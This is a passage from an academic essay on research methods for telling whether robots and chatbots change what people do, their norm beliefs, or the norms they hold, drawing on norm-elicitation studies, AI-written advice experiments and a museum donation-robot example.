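| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

People thus regarded taking $3 as clearly worse than giving only $2, although both leave the players with $8 and $2. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict what a separate group would do with real money. They assumed that the value of an action *a* to a person is

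*u*(*a*) = *V*(*π*(*a*)) + *γN*(*a*)

where *π*(*a*) is the money it brings, *V* is how much the person values that money, *N*(*a*) is the rating of the action, and *γ* is how much the person cares about norms. They report that the ratings explain most of the variation in behaviour between versions of the game, and that people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. Because raters and choosers were different people, nobody could have adjusted a rating to excuse a choice.

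The formula also suggests two ways a robot might change a gift without changing the money at stake. Norm change would alter *N*(*a*), while norm activation might leave *N*(*a*) alone and raise the weight *γ* for as long as the visitor has the norm in mind. Krupka and Weber treat *γ* as fairly stable, so a temporary rise in *γ* is an extension of their model.

To use Krupka and Weber's method, the museum would ask visitors who had met the robot, and others who hadn't, to rate gifts of nothing, one pound, five pounds and so on. If everyone in the room has just heard the robot announce that a decent person gives three pounds, they can easily coordinate on "three pounds" even if nobody believes it. Paying people to match the answers of visitors who never met the robot would avoid this. The museum should also find out separately how many visitors actually give, because the method measures what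 people approve of, not what they do.

Some evidence suggests that the answers don't depend much on who is asked, even when some respondents stand to gain from the norm. In a follow-up to Krupka and Weber's study, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that ratings were stable across dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) applied the method to chatbots in two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In the first, participants rated ways of splitting £10 when either a person or a language model acting for that person made the decision. They rated the model's offers as less appropriate, but the most common response did not shift, so a researcher who looked only at that response would have missed the difference. The second experiment used the ultimatum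 game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. Participants found it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's, but no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer than for a person to do so. These are norms *about* machines, which someone might also mistake for a machine's influence on norms, although they could arise without a chatbot changing anyone's mind.

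Asking about norms can change behaviour. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), language models played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. When the researchers asked the models after each round what contribution was typical and what was acceptable, average contributions rose by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens out of ten, depending on the model. The models saw their earlier answers when making later decisions, so the questions acted as an intervention as well as a measurement. Such questions may also affect people, who remember what they have just told a researcher, so it is safer to put them to a separate group.

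### Observing what people do

Choices with real consequences are better evidence of behaviour modulation than statements about what someone would do. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes a convenient task. One player rolls a die and reports the number to a second player, who then rolls and reports too. If the reports match, each player gets 50 cents per spot, so two sixes earn them $3 each. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Honest first reports should average 3.5, and a much higher average means some people are lying.

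Players read advice before they reported. People wrote some of this advice for a $3 bonus, which one group of writers received if the reader was honest and another if the reader reported a six. An AI trained on these texts wrote the rest. Some players read no advice, so comparing them with the others measures the total effect of advice. Comparing the human and AI texts shows whether the writer matters. Some participants knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice and others didn't, so a difference between them can only come from knowing the source.

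*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) also measured beliefs about norms. When the source was hidden, people who had read AI-written advice to be dishonest scored 33.67 on average for perceived injunctive norms (what people approve of), compared with 24.65 for people who had read nothing. For descriptive norms (what people do), the averages were 75.09 and 65.97. These differences are about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Advice to be honest did not significantly change either belief.

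This is direct evidence that a machine's text can change norm beliefs, but it doesn't show that the changed beliefs made people lie. The text might have given people the idea of lying, and they might then have decided that everybody does it. If researchers ask about norms only after participants have made their reports, they can't tell whether a belief was a reason for lying or an excuse for it.

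Delayed tests help show whether a change outlasts the system that caused it. Ideally, people would make a new decision weeks later, with no robot or chatbot around, and be compared with a group that started with similar views, because without that group regression to the mean can look like a lasting effect. Transfer tests change the situation as well. Someone who has internalised the view that visitors should support free museums ought to give more at a different museum with a different donation box. If she gives more only where she met the robot, habit or memory is a better explanation. But a failed transfer test doesn't prove that she hasn't internalised a norm, because she may sincerely hold one that she thinks applies only to museums without an entrance fee.

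### Objects and people for comparison

An experiment that compares a robot with an empty space measures the combined effect of everything about the robot, including its size. Researchers can narrow down the cause by replacing the robot with something else. If a large potted plant raises donations just as much, visitors were probably responding to an obstacle or to something new near the donation box. A switched-off robot keeps the appearance but removes the movement, while a loudspeaker that plays the robot's sentence keeps only the words.

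If the loudspeaker works as well as the robot, the result would refute the claim that a robot's body adds something to its message. The robot still influenced its visitors, and may well have done so through norms, though people often misread such results as showing otherwise. The museum could have had the same effect for less money by using a loudspeaker.

Any claim that machines are especially persuasive or especially weak needs a human comparison, which is fair only if the person says the same things at about the same length. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's advantage over champion debaters largely disappeared when they limited the AI to human length and speed, so an unrestricted comparison partly measures how much text each can produce and how quickly. Even if a robot and a person are equally influential, that is no evidence that the robot is as much a moral agent as the person.

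### Can the three be separated in practice?

Someone might accept the distinctions but deny that anyone can apply them, because beliefs and conduct affect each other. Suppose the donation box is made of glass. In the first week, the robot blocks the exit, so people notice the box and give more. This is only behaviour modulation. By the third week, new visitors see that the box is full and conclude that most people give and that others expect them to give too. The robot now influences giving through a norm, even though it is standing in the same spot and still hasn't said anything.

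The glass box also violates the statistical assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, because Tuesday's visitors can see the money left by Monday's. The museum could solve this by emptying the box every night, but then norms would have no chance to develop. Alternatively, researchers could assign some museums to have a robot and others not, and follow them all for months. This would measure the combined effect, including any new norm, but it would be much harder to tell how much each route contributed.

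This shows that the answer can depend on how long one waits, not that the question is meaningless. The visitors in the first week gave without any change in belief, while those in the third week had a new belief. Muralidharan and colleagues provide some evidence that belief and behaviour can diverge even in groups that interact repeatedly. When they disrupted their artificial societies, the models' expectations recovered faster than their contributions did. A researcher who tracked only contributions would have underestimated the norm's strength.

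A more philosophical version of the objection is that, if moral agency depends on social practice, a chatbot might help make itself an agent by persuading a whole society to hold chatbots responsible. The persuasion would be one cause of the new practice, just as a campaign may lead to a law. To find out whether the practice held the chatbot answerable, we would still examine the practice rather than count the people the chatbot had persuaded.

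The objection is a good reason to avoid precise estimates. It would be reckless to claim that 17% of a robot's effect comes through changes in norm beliefs when the figure depends on untestable assumptions. A researcher who can't divide the effect this way can still report the total effect, any change in beliefs, and how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the apparent link between the effect and the change in beliefs.

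The table lists what each claim needs. The last column describes results that would count against the claim if the study was large enough to detect an effect that matters.

| Claim | Measure | Necessary control | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see the system as a moral agent | Ratings on a tested scale such as Banks's | The same ratings for a person and for an ordinary machine | Ratings no higher than for the ordinary machine |
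| The system responds to moral reasons | Changes in its verdicts when a relevant fact changes | Cases in which only the wording changes | Verdicts that change as often with the wording as with the facts |
| The system is a moral agent on the demanding account | Reasons-responsiveness in what it does, with an argument that it can fairly answer for its acts | Simpler explanations of the same conduct, such as imitation | Failure to respond to reasons, or a sound argument that blaming it would be unfair |
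| The system changes what people do | Observed choices | Random assignment, with a group that does not meet the system | The same choices in both groups, for every kind of person |
| The system changes a norm belief | Paid norm elicitation, and guesses about what others do | The same questions for people who have not met the system | The same answers in both groups |
| The system activates a norm | Choices, and whether the norm came to mind, with beliefs unchanged | People who do not hold the norm, and a distraction with no moral content | An equal effect on people who do not hold the norm |
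| The system changes conduct through a norm belief | Choices and beliefs, with the belief varied or held fixed | The system's effect when the belief cannot change | An effect just as large when the belief cannot change |
| People have internalised the view | Later choices in new situations, without the system | Similar people who never met the system | No difference once the system has gone |
| Machines have a special power to influence people | Any of the measures of influence above | A person and an inert object that deliver the same message | An equal effect from the person or the object |
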